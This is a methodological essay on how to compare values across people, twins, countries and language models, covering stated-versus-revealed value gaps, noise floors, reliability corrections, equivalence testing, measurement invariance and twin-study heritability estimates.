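A researcher also has to decide whether to compare what learners say they value or what they do. In people, general values often predict behaviour poorly. Van den Berg and colleagues tested this in three Dutch samples, using self-reported behaviour. In the first, of 2,320 people, those who cared more about harm and fairness were not significantly more likely to volunteer and did not provide significantly more informal care. In the second, 1,396 people rated statements about group loyalty, reciprocity, deference and fairness, and reported how well they had followed the rules during the first Covid lockdown. These four values explained at most 2.7 percent of the variation in compliance beyond what age, gender and education explained.

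The third sample, of 2,379 people, suggests that part of the problem is how general the questions are. The same scores for harm and fairness were only weakly related to eating meat substitutes, with a standardised coefficient of 0.07. Questions about harm and fairness towards animals did better, at 0.23, though they barely predicted how often people ate chicken. (A coefficient of 0.23 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the questions eat substitutes more often by about 0.23 standard deviations.)

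Values may predict behaviour better in the people who hold them most strongly. In a sample of Australian adults, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues found that highly important values correlated more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important ones did (*How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*). The strength of the relation also depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, but benevolence and security only marginally.

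Behaviour is an imperfect measure of values too, because it also depends on circumstances. Whether someone provides informal care, for example, depends partly on whether a relative is ill. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish how important a value is to a person in general from how important it is at a particular moment. Someone who values benevolence will not act on it all day, but will respond more readily when a situation calls for it. This is a reason to compare many acts and, where possible, to put both learners in the same situations, which is much easier with AI models than with people.

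Language models show a similar gap, but its size depends on how one measures it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI, such as truthfulness and privacy. They had each model compare the values in pairs to get its stated ranking, and choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas to get its revealed ranking. They computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

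When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when Mahajan and colleagues let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing the values, and left those answers out of the stated ranking. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of the 24 models, because too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero in that condition is therefore weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

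Measured agreement depends on the index as well as the answer options. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, recorded whether seven models agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and then had each model choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The choice contradicted the stated view in only 14 to 19 percent of 7,392 cases. But their main index was the F1 score for "disagree", which ignores cases where the stated view and the choice both counted as "agree". If *a* is the number of cases where both counted as "disagree" and *m* is the number of mismatches, F1 is 2*a* / (2*a* + *m*). Since most answers were "agree", the F1 scores were much lower than raw agreement, ranging from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches, but GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score.

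*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises Shen and colleagues for not comparing this gap with the one in people. Huang and colleagues made that comparison by giving their ten models and 47 people a standard values questionnaire and the Reddit scenarios. Stated and chosen priorities correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so on this measure the models are only slightly less consistent than people.

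The same data show that whether two learners seem to have the same values can depend on whether the test measures their words or their actions. On the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models, while all the other pairs were above 0.85. In the scenarios, Gemini was almost indistinguishable from the rest.

A model may choose one action from a list and take a different one in practice. Song and colleagues compared models' descriptions of their own habits with their behaviour on real tasks. The habit a model reported was its most common one on 50.9 percent of the aspects of behaviour studied, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. This concerns working habits more than values, but it is a reason not to substitute a model's account of itself for observation.

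### Which index suits which claim

| Claim about two learners | Suitable index | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| They will usually give a user the same answer | Raw agreement on a random sample of real requests | Agreement on contested requests alone |
| They make the same exceptions to common judgements | Cohen's kappa | Raw agreement, and how often each learner gives the rarer answer |
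| They have the same priorities | Spearman's correlation between their rankings | How strong the preferences are, and which acts each learner connects with each value |
| They are equally likely to give each answer | Total variation distance for each question, then averaged | How many times each learner answered |

The claim about 20 retrained models is about how often two of them will choose differently, so the right measure is the share of dilemmas on which they disagree. The claim about twins uses the average gap between their ratings from 0 to 100, which takes into account the strength of each opinion. But a twin who tends to give extreme ratings will look far from one who stays near the middle, even if both put the 50 statements in the same order. Reporting the rank correlation as well would show when this happens.

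## Separating differences in values from noise in the measurement

Suppose a laboratory gives two copies of one model the same 500 dilemmas. Because their answers are partly random, the copies might choose differently on 6 percent. The claim about 20 retrained models allowed disagreement on at most 5 percent, so these copies would fail that test even though their weights are identical. Likewise, someone who rates 50 statements about right and wrong today will give somewhat different ratings next month.

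The *noise floor* is how much a learner's results differ when a researcher measures its values twice. Two learners with the same values would still differ by about that much, so researchers should compare the difference between learners with the noise floor rather than with zero.

### Comparing two learners with the noise floor

Suppose each of two learners gives the same answer to 85 percent of questions when a researcher repeats them, and the two learners agree with each other on 80 percent. A difference between the learners would explain only 5 of the 20 points of disagreement, because each learner changes its own answer to 15 percent of the questions.

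If one learner says yes to a yes/no question with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The first agrees with itself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the second with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The average of the two self-agreements minus the agreement between the learners is (*p* − *q*)². The 5-point gap could therefore mean that the learners always give opposite answers to 5 questions in 100 and are equally likely to say yes on each of the others. It could also mean that their chances of saying yes differ by about 22 percentage points on every question. Repeating each question several times would distinguish these cases.

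The formula uses both learners' self-agreement because using only one can be misleading. If A always says yes to a question and B says yes 60 percent of the time, they agree 60 percent of the time, but B agrees with itself only 52 percent of the time. Measuring only B's self-agreement would therefore make B seem closer to A than to itself.

Subtracting the average gap caused by noise from the average gap between twins' ratings understates the real difference, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose twins' ratings are 10 points apart on average, and each twin's own ratings move by an average of 6 points between sessions. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the difference that remains after removing the noise is √(10² − 6²) = 8 points, while simple subtraction gives 4.

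*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) measured a noise floor for eight models. Each model answered 42 questions about matters such as human nature, the source of morality and the purpose of life, ten times each, with the answer options shuffled every time. Two different models gave different answers 22 percent of the time on average, and a single model differed from itself 13 percent of the time, so more than half of the apparent disagreement between models was noise. The noise ranged from 5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a floor measured on one model can't be used for another.

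A noise floor also depends on what the researcher changes between the two measurements. A model with random sampling turned off will give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question, but a new wording might change many of its answers. The repeat measurement should vary everything that could differ by accident when a researcher compares two learners, such as the wording, the order of the options, the day or the interviewer. People may also remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

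The researcher's own analysis can add noise. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports how models choose between treatments when medical values conflict. In the typical case, each of ten models gave the same recommendation every time. But when the researchers relabeled which values each option served, the full ranking of four values they inferred from the models' choices stayed the same for only 2 of 12 models, and the top value stayed the same for only 6.

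### Spearman's correction for unreliability

Noise also lowers correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman devised a formula for estimating what a correlation would be without it. The formula uses each measurement's *reliability*, which is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. A researcher can estimate reliability by measuring twice and correlating the results. If *r* is the observed correlation between two learners' ratings, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of their ratings, then

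corrected correlation = *r* / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

Suppose two learners' ratings of 50 statements correlate at 0.63, and each learner's ratings correlate at 0.7 with its own ratings a month later. Correcting for noise gives a correlation of 0.63 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.90, so the learners' priorities are much more alike than they first seemed. The formula works because noise spreads out each learner's ratings without making the two sets rise and fall together. Researchers who study twins face the same problem, because measurement errors make twins look less alike than they are.

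The correction assumes that the errors in one learner's ratings are unrelated to the errors in the other's and to what either learner really values. It also assumes that the reliabilities reflect the same kinds of noise that affect the comparison. If these assumptions fail, the correction can be too large.

For example, suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.7. Noise alone would lower the observed correlation to 0.35. But if both learners tire by the end of the same long questionnaire, and their errors correlate at 0.5, the shared errors add 0.15 and the observed correlation is 0.50. The formula then gives 0.71, which is further from the true correlation than the uncorrected 0.50.

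Underestimating the reliabilities also causes overcorrection. If both learners changed their minds about a few things during the month, their ratings might correlate with their earlier ones at only 0.6. The formula would count this real change as noise and return 1.05, which is impossible for a correlation. Even when the assumptions hold, the correction increases uncertainty. If the observed correlation could plausibly be between 0.53 and 0.73, the corrected one could be between 0.76 and the maximum of 1. A researcher should report the observed correlation and the reliabilities next to the corrected figure.

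### Why finding no difference does not show sameness

In most statistical tests, a researcher assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data would then be surprising. If the data would not be surprising, the learners may have the same values, or the study may have been too small or noisy to reveal a difference. Someone who gave three pairs of twins five questions each would rarely find a significant difference.

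*Equivalence testing* reverses the usual starting assumption that the learners don't differ. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the researcher concludes that the learners are equivalent only if the data make this implausible. In the simplest version, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must lie inside the margin. A small or noisy study produces a wide interval, so it can't show equivalence merely by failing to detect a difference.

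Lalonde, Cila and colleagues (2015), in *Are We Really That Different From Each Other?*, compared what 414 young Canadians of South Asian, Italian, Chinese and Western European descent wanted in a partner. Participants rated qualities such as dependability and maturity from 0 to 6. The group averages ranged from 4.75 to 4.93, and an ordinary test found no significant difference between them. The groups also passed an equivalence test, but its margin was generous, corresponding to about 0.74 standard deviations in a comparison of two groups, and the same data would have failed with a margin half as large.

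Lalonde and colleagues also describe how they once made two groups look more different than they were. In a 2004 study, participants rated 26 qualities, but the researchers reported only six traditional ones, such as family reputation, on which South Asian and European Canadians differed. They left out the qualities that both groups valued most, such as love and a dependable character. Someone who wanted to show sameness could report only the qualities on which the groups agreed, which is a reason to fix the questions in advance along with the margin.

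An equivalence test needs enough learners, and adding statements can't make up for having too few. Ten thousand statements would measure the distance between one pair of twins very precisely, but the next pair might be much closer. Suppose the true distance varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and measuring one pair with 50 statements adds an error of 3 points. The standard error of the average over *N* pairs is then √(6² + 3²) / √*N*, or 2.1 points for 10 pairs. Using ten times as many statements lowers it only to 1.9 points, while using four times as many pairs lowers it to 1.1.

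The claim about twins set a limit of 12 points. If the true average distance is 10, a researcher needs about 70 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual 5 percent level, that the average is below 12. If the true average is 11, the researcher needs about 280 pairs. Even with unlimited statements, a study would need about 56 pairs when the true average is 10.

Sample size is easy to overestimate with AI models. The 190 pairs of retrained models are not independent, because they come from only 20 models. Asking the same model again doesn't enlarge the sample of models either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat ten rounds of a questionnaire as repeated measurements of one subject. They also warn that their eight models are not independent cases, since the models share training text and methods. Twenty retrainings of one base model can likewise support a claim about that base model,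 but they provide little evidence about how much other models vary between training runs.

### How much language models' answers shift

The noise floor for language models can be high. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They turned off random sampling, then reversed the order of the answer options or had the models reply with a number instead of words. With answers scored from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. A researcher who used different formats for two models could mistake the effect of the format for a cultural difference.

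Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made the model say which of two countries' people it would rather save, it favoured some countries, as in the original study. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among the 11 countries. The original ranking therefore depended on forcing a choice, but GPT-4o might still treat the countries unequally if it had to allocate scarce medicine, because a neutral answer can hide a preference.

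Some changes to how a question is presented affect a model's answers more than others. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They also had 150 Americans answer both the original items and reworded ones. Most models were about as consistent as the people when the items were reworded. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options, which usually has little effect on people, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt had less effect, and most models kept at least 75 percent of their answers.

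Rewording a questionnaire can change the conclusion drawn from it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire in different languages. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 appeared 2.125 points further to the right on economic questions in one language than in another. With reworded questions, the difference was −0.03 points.

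Models seem more consistent when they choose between concrete actions. Huang and colleagues found that prompt wording moderately affected what models said about their own values but hardly affected their choices in the Reddit scenarios. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values based on short scenarios, reports that models made the same choice with and without step-by-step reasoning 90 to 97 percent of the time. Changing the randomness of their sampling barely changed the order of their values.

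Models' responses to scenarios can still be unstable. Khan and colleagues also had models judge cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Many of the models in these studies are old, however. Claude Opus 5 had a self-disagreement rate of 5 percent when the options were shuffled, which suggests that some newer models are much steadier.

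Agents that carry out long tasks have more chances to diverge from one run to the next. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions that required searching for information. Across the ten runs of a question, a model took on average between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions. Comparisons based on a single run ranked the models wrongly 29.3 percent of the time. These tasks test skill, but measuring an agent's values from a single run would face the same problem.

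### Whether the instability belongs to the values

Some of this instability may be part of a learner's values rather than an error in measuring them. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may tell a painful truth on Monday and a comforting lie on Tuesday. If values vary with the situation, as Pope holds, we should also expect some instability. Correcting for noise would then remove some of what the researcher set out to measure.

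Suppose one model always refuses to help with a certain kind of fraud, and another refuses nine times in ten. By the formula for yes/no questions, the gap above the noise floor is (1 − 0.9)², or 1 point. But the second model helps with one fraud in ten, which a bank would probably consider a serious difference. Two learners that both answer every dilemma by tossing a coin have no gap at all, but it would be an overstatement to say that they share the same values.

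A better way to separate the two kinds of instability is to check what makes the answers change. If a model's answer changes when options A and B are swapped, the variation has nothing to do with right and wrong. If its answers vary only when two serious considerations are closely balanced, and become consistent when the stakes rise on one side, the variation probably reflects its values. Sensitivity to the order of options might still matter in practice, since a model that favours the first option in a test may also favour the first name on a list of job applicants.

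There is little evidence that models give varying answers because their values conflict. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports no significant relation between the number of values at stake in a medical case and how much models' recommendations varied. However, the recommendations varied so little that such a relation would have been hard to detect. Mehta found that the four agents ranked in the same order for consistency on programming tasks as on factual questions. This suggests that consistency is partly a stable property of a model, but Mehta tested only four, and neither set of tasks was about values.

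Khan and colleagues go further and argue that models largely construct their answers in response to how a question is asked. If so, there may be no stable preference for a correction to recover. This seems too strong for models that make the same choices when the question is reworded and the options are shuffled, but it may be right for a model that keeps 19 percent of its answers. The uncorrected agreement is the relevant figure for claims about what users will experience, but a researcher making a claim about what two learners value should also report the noise floor and show which questions the instability comes from.

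### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in both learners

Repeating a questionnaire can't reveal an error that recurs every time. If one learner tends to agree with whatever it reads, its answers may be consistent and still misrepresent its values. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if respondents who hold a value equally strongly have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving a language model a human personality test to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number that isn't a pulse.

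Researchers usually test invariance with a model of how people answer. If *v* is how strongly a person holds a value, the answer to question *i* is

*xᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *bᵢv* + noise,

where *bᵢ* is how much the answer depends on the value, and *aᵢ* is the level the answer starts from. *Configural* invariance means that the same questions reflect the same values in every group. *Metric* invariance means that each *bᵢ* is also equal across groups, so that a researcher can compare how values relate to other things. *Scalar* invariance means that each *aᵢ* is equal too, which a comparison of average scores requires. For example, if politeness leads everyone in one country to add half a point when rating the importance of obeying the law, that country will seem more law-abiding than it is.

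*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) examines answers from about 3,000 people in eight countries to a questionnaire on 19 of Schwartz's values. An earlier analysis of these data, which required exact equality between countries, had found metric invariance for all 19 values but scalar invariance for only 10. When Cieciuch and colleagues allowed small differences in *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, all 19 passed. So for nine of the values, whether the countries' averages can be compared depends on how much inequality the researcher tolerates. The participants were volunteers, so the result might not hold for whole populations.

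Other questionnaires do worse. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* advises against comparing cultures' average scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a common measure of moral values that Jung and colleagues also gave to models.

The gap between people and language models is much wider. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people who had taken a personality test online. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers then had each model fill in a second test 100 times while playing different characters. People's answers to this test fall into five groups that match five personality traits, but none of the models' answers did, so the test lacked even configural invariance.

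Newer models have the same problem. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire that contains opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who rates both at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 has shown a tendency to agree, but no sign of being anxious or calm. People who agreed more with the anxious statements agreed less with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82), but models that agreed more with the anxious statements also agreed more with the calm ones (+0.68). A general tendency to choose high or low numbers explained 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, and only 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The tendency was weaker in the most capable models but still present.

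Such a tendency can also make Spearman's correction misleading. Because the tendency recurs in every session, it counts as reliability, and the formula does not remove it. If two models share the tendency, their scores may correlate strongly for reasons unrelated to what they value.

Models may also differ in how readily they describe themselves as having feelings. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, empathy and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in the scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed inner experiences, and partly how much it favoured socially desirable answers. Two models that would treat a grieving user the same way could therefore get different empathy scores because only one says it feels sad.

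These tests of invariance need many respondents, so a researcher can't run them on one pair of twins or two models. But the researcher can include opposite statements to check that each learner reverses its answers, and can compare the answers with behaviour. When Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour, models with lower sexism scores tended to write reference letters with more gender stereotypes, and models with lower racism scores tended to show larger differences between the neighbourhoods they recommended to Black users and to white users. Two retrained copies of one model probably interpret a questionnaire more similarly than a person and a model do, so a small gap between their scores is easier to trust. But retraining could still change how readily a model agrees with statements without changing its choices.

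## What comparisons of countries and twins show under different measures

Comparisons of countries and of twins are the closest researchers have to experiments on how people learn their values. Both can make human values look either robust or sensitive to the details of learning, depending on how researchers score the answers.

### How far the answers of two countries overlap

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. It compared every pair of countries on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten basic values, several moral attitudes and trust in other people. It also compared groups that differed in gender, age, education, income or religion.

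The usual measure of the gap between two groups is *Cohen's d*, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hanel and colleagues turn *d* into the *percentage of common responses*, which is the area that the two groups' bell curves share. If Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point *x* standard deviations from its centre, then

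common responses = 100 × 2Φ(−*d*/2).

When *d* is small (0.2), the two groups' answers overlap by 92 percent. The overlap is 80 percent for a medium *d* and still 69 percent for a large one. With an 80 percent overlap, if 100 people from each of two countries answered, 80 from the first could be paired with 80 from the second who gave the same answers, leaving 20 unmatched on each side.

Different measures can give different impressions of the same data, as they do for trust in science. On a scale from 1 to 10, 911 Yemenis expressed more trust in science on average than 2,202 Americans did. The difference was far too large to attribute to sampling error, and *d* was 0.51, but the two countries' responses overlapped by 80 percent.

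Both *d* and the overlap depend on how much people within each country vary. If nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer, even a small gap between two countries leaves little overlap. Hanel and colleagues therefore add a third measure, the *absolute effect*, which compares the gap between the two medians (the middle answers) with the length of the scale:

absolute effect = 100 × (median A − median B) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

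The two countries furthest apart in their trust in science were India and Libya, with medians of 6.33 and 9.67. For this pair, *d* was 1.60 and the overlap was only 42 percent. The absolute effect was 100 × 3.34/9, or 37, so the medians were a little over a third of the scale apart. But both medians were above the midpoint of 5.5, as was the average in all 60 countries. The typical person in either country therefore trusts science, and Indians and Libyans differ mostly in how much they trust it.

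Averaged over all 22 variables, two countries shared 84 percent of responses and had an absolute effect of 14. Other groups were more similar, and men and women shared 97 percent. Hanel and colleagues call two groups more different than similar only if they share fewer than half of their responses and their medians are more than half the scale apart. Fewer than 1 percent of the comparisons met both conditions, and all of those were between countries.

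This threshold is lenient, because the overlap falls below half only when *d* exceeds 1.35, which is far above what psychologists call large. With a threshold of 85 percent, Americans and Yemenis would count as different.

The type of graph a researcher uses also affects how similar two groups seem to readers. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of two invented groups and asked how similar the groups were. When the true overlap was 80 percent, people who saw two overlapping curves estimated it at 78 percent on average, but people who saw the usual bar chart of averages estimated it at 65 percent.

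### What a large overlap can hide

Overlap describes the bulk of two groups, but some effects of values depend on a few extreme people. Suppose two countries differ by a *d* of 0.5 in how willing people are to use violence for a political cause, which means 80 percent of their responses overlap. If only people at least two standard deviations above the calmer country's average ever act, they make up 2.3 percent of that country and 6.7 percent of the other. At three standard deviations, the shares are 0.13 and 0.62 percent, so the second country's share is between four and five times as large. Real answers may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, but whether or not they do, a measure of overlap would barely reflect such a difference.

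Group decisions can also magnify a small gap. Suppose the two countries each hold a referendum on the same law, and people vote yes if their conviction is above the midpoint between the two countries' averages. With a *d* of 0.51, the gap between Americans and Yemenis, about 60 percent would vote yes in one country and 40 percent in the other, so only the first would pass the law.

Hanel and colleagues found that countries had over 90 percent of responses in common on Schwartz's values. But they also cite research in which national averages for some of these values, such as self-direction, correlated at more than 0.60 with how democratic or peaceful a country was. Differences that look negligible between individuals can therefore accompany large differences between societies. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since living in a democracy may teach people to value self-direction.

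Like other comparisons of distributions, the overlap doesn't show whether individuals agree. If two groups have identical bell curves, their overlap is 100 percent, yet two people picked at random will differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. If the two people come from countries whose averages are half a standard deviation apart, the figure rises only to 1.20. Coming from different countries therefore adds only modestly to the large differences that already exist between people in the same country.

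Random errors make countries look more alike than they are, because they widen the spread of answers within each country, which lowers *d* and increases the overlap. The World Values Survey measures each of Schwartz's values with a single question, so the errors may be large. If the reliability were 0.5, an observed *d* of 0.39, the average between countries, would correspond to a true *d* of 0.55, and the overlap would fall from about 85 to 78 percent. Countries would still look fairly similar.

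### Values on which countries differ more

On some of the 22 variables, the gap between countries is very large, far above the average. On sexual and personal matters such as abortion and homosexuality, where 1 meant never justifiable and 10 always justifiable, the median was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands. The two countries had 6 percent of responses in common, and the absolute effect was 67. On domestic violence, Rwanda and Sweden had 28 percent of responses in common, although the average Rwandan also considered it more unjustifiable than justifiable.

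Hanel and colleagues say their results probably depend on the choice of variables. For instance, most groups might agree about whether it is appropriate to joke about a religion or burn its scriptures, but disagree much more about whether someone who does so deserves physical punishment or death.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three questionnaires to avoid relying on just one. The first was given to 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, the second to representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and the third, the World Values Survey, to 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about the priority of values. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important almost everywhere. Only conformity varied as expected if each culture had its own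 shared view of it.

Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two artefacts: differences in how people use rating scales, and people's tendency to judge themselves against their compatriots. Their conclusion counts strongly against the idea that culture determines values, though culture could still affect how people apply their values, as with equality in Turkey.

A later study, *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025), measures which parts of life vary most between countries. It covers 243 questions from the World Values Survey in 59 countries, and 139 of those questions in a larger set of about 147,000 people in 88 countries. Its main measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in answers that lies between countries. This equals *B*/(*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance between countries and *W* is the variance within them.

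Religious values, sexuality, social trust and beliefs about outsiders varied a good deal between countries. Economic values, views of science and technology, and the qualities people want in children varied less. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* treats an intraclass correlation above 15 percent as high and one below 3 percent as very low. Hanel and colleagues cite estimates that values vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them, so 6 to 10 percent of the variation is between countries.

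So a large change in experience, from one country's schools, laws and religion to another's, shifts most basic values only a little compared with how much neighbours differ. But it can shift values about sex and religion most of the way across the scale. Neither result explains why neighbours differ so much, which researchers investigate by studying twins.

### Splitting differences between people into three parts

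*How to estimate heritability*, a guide for epidemiologists, describes the standard twin method, which compares how alike identical and fraternal pairs are. The method divides the variation among people into a genetic part *G*, a *shared* part *S* from surroundings that make twins in one family alike, and a *nonshared* part *N* from everything else. The three parts add up to 1, and *G* is the heritability.

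Identical twins raised together have all of *G* and *S* in common, so their scores should correlate at *G* + *S*. Fraternal twins have half of *G* and all of *S* in common, so theirs should correlate at *G*/2 + *S*. Subtracting one from the other gives three formulas, which Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, set out as follows (with *r*₁ for identical twins and *r*₂ for fraternal twins):

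*G* = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

*S* = 2*r*₂ − *r*₁

*N* = 1 − *r*₁.

Suppose identical twins' scores for how much they value tradition correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. Then *G* is 0.40, *S* is 0.05 and *N* is 0.55, so more than half of the variation seems to come from things that differ between two people with the same genes and home.

Part of that 0.55 is noise. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, then 0.25 of the variation in scores is measurement error, all of which is included in *N*. The true nonshared part is 0.30 out of the remaining 0.75, or 0.40. Spearman's correction, which raises the two correlations to 0.60 and 0.33, gives the same result, with a genetic part of 0.53 and a shared part of 0.07. Noise therefore makes twins look less alike, although it makes countries look more alike.

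These are shares of variance, which is in squared units, so they don't directly measure how far apart two twins are. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between identical twins is √(1 − *r*₁) times the average gap between unrelated people. With a corrected correlation of 0.60, this is √0.40, or 63 percent. Someone who hears that nonshared influences account for 40 percent of the variation may imagine that twins are much closer than this. The earlier claim that twins differ less than half as much as unrelated people would be false here, because it requires a correlation above 0.75.

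The shares also do not measure how large the differences are in absolute terms. If everyone in a town rates honesty between 90 and 96 out of 100, both twins and strangers nearly agree, even if *N* is 0.40. A cause's share can change even when its effects stay the same. If genes and other influences each contribute a variance of 4, heritability is 0.50. If a school reform gave children more similar experiences and reduced the variance from other influences to 2, heritability would rise to 0.67, though the genes had the same effects.

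### What twin studies of values have found

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), by Twito and Knafo-Noam, reviews all the published twin studies of values. For most values and in most studies, identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. The shared family environment generally had a weaker effect, and nonshared influences contributed to every value.

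The range is so wide that it rules out little. It also excludes nonsignificant estimates, many of which would presumably be lower. The most important results for sensitivity are that the nonshared part was never zero and that growing up in the same home had a rather small effect. The second result may surprise parents who hope to pass on their values through upbringing, and the review discusses how to reconcile it with research on how families teach values.

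The split between genes and family also depends on assumptions about how twins live. Suppose 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.45 exists because people treat them more alike than fraternal twins. Without it, the correlation would be 0.40 and the genetic part would be 0.30 instead of 0.40, because the formula doubles any error in the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a blog post on the history of these models, makes the related point that cultural inheritance can look just like genetic inheritance unless researchers have special data to separate them.

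A German study of political attitudes shows which of the three parts is the most dependable. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) analysed answers from 1,440 families with twins, including parents and other siblings. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, convention and obedience, and social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Both attitudes are close to what Schwartz calls values.

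The researchers scored the same answers about authoritarianism and social dominance orientation in three ways: as plain averages, as scores that removed what the two attitudes have in common, and as estimates corrected for random error and the peculiarities of single questions. Twins and other relatives looked least alike when the common part was removed and most alike on the corrected estimates. After the correction, nonshared influences accounted for 14 percent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 percent in social dominance orientation. By the square-root rule, identical twins would differ 37 percent as much as unrelated people in authoritarianism and 61 percent as much in social dominance orientation, so the claim about twins would hold only for authoritarianism.

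These figures are uncertain. Each attitude was measured with only four questions, whose internal consistency was low (0.59 and 0.50), so the correction was large. The corrected models also fell short of the usual standard on one of the two indices of fit that Kandler and colleagues used. But an earlier German study that they describe gives similar nonshared parts. Its corrected correlations between identical twins were 0.88 for authoritarianism and 0.66 for social dominance, which leave nonshared parts of 12 and 34 percent.

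Estimates of the genetic part are less consistent. In the earlier study, fraternal twins correlated at 0.62 on social dominance, nearly as high as identical twins, so the simple formula gives a heritability of only 8 percent. In the newer study, the genetic part was about as large for social dominance as for authoritarianism. People also tend to choose partners who share their politics, so their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. The simple formula counts some of the resulting resemblance as an effect of the family environment. This doesn't affect the estimate of the nonshared part, which depends only on identical twins.

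Kandler and colleagues also found that surroundings shared by twins but not their other siblings made adult twins more alike in authoritarianism, though they had no clear effect at age 15. They suggest that twins may talk about politics more as they grow up and influence each other. If so, twins are not independent repetitions of the same upbringing, in the way that separate training runs of an AI model are independent. Twins may influence each other for decades, which would make human values look less sensitive to accidents than they are.

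### Whether the nonshared part is chance

The nonshared part is the closest human counterpart to the effect of a new seed. But it also includes the effects of different friends, teachers and illnesses, which can change what each twin is taught, and it often includes measurement error. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should keep the error separate, because heritability is supposed to describe differences between people, not how one person varies between measurements.

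They show how much damage the usual practice can do. Suppose a researcher averages *T* repeated measurements of each person, and the spread of one person's results is *R* times the spread of true scores across people. Each twin correlation then shrinks by a factor of

1 / (1 + *R*²/*T*).

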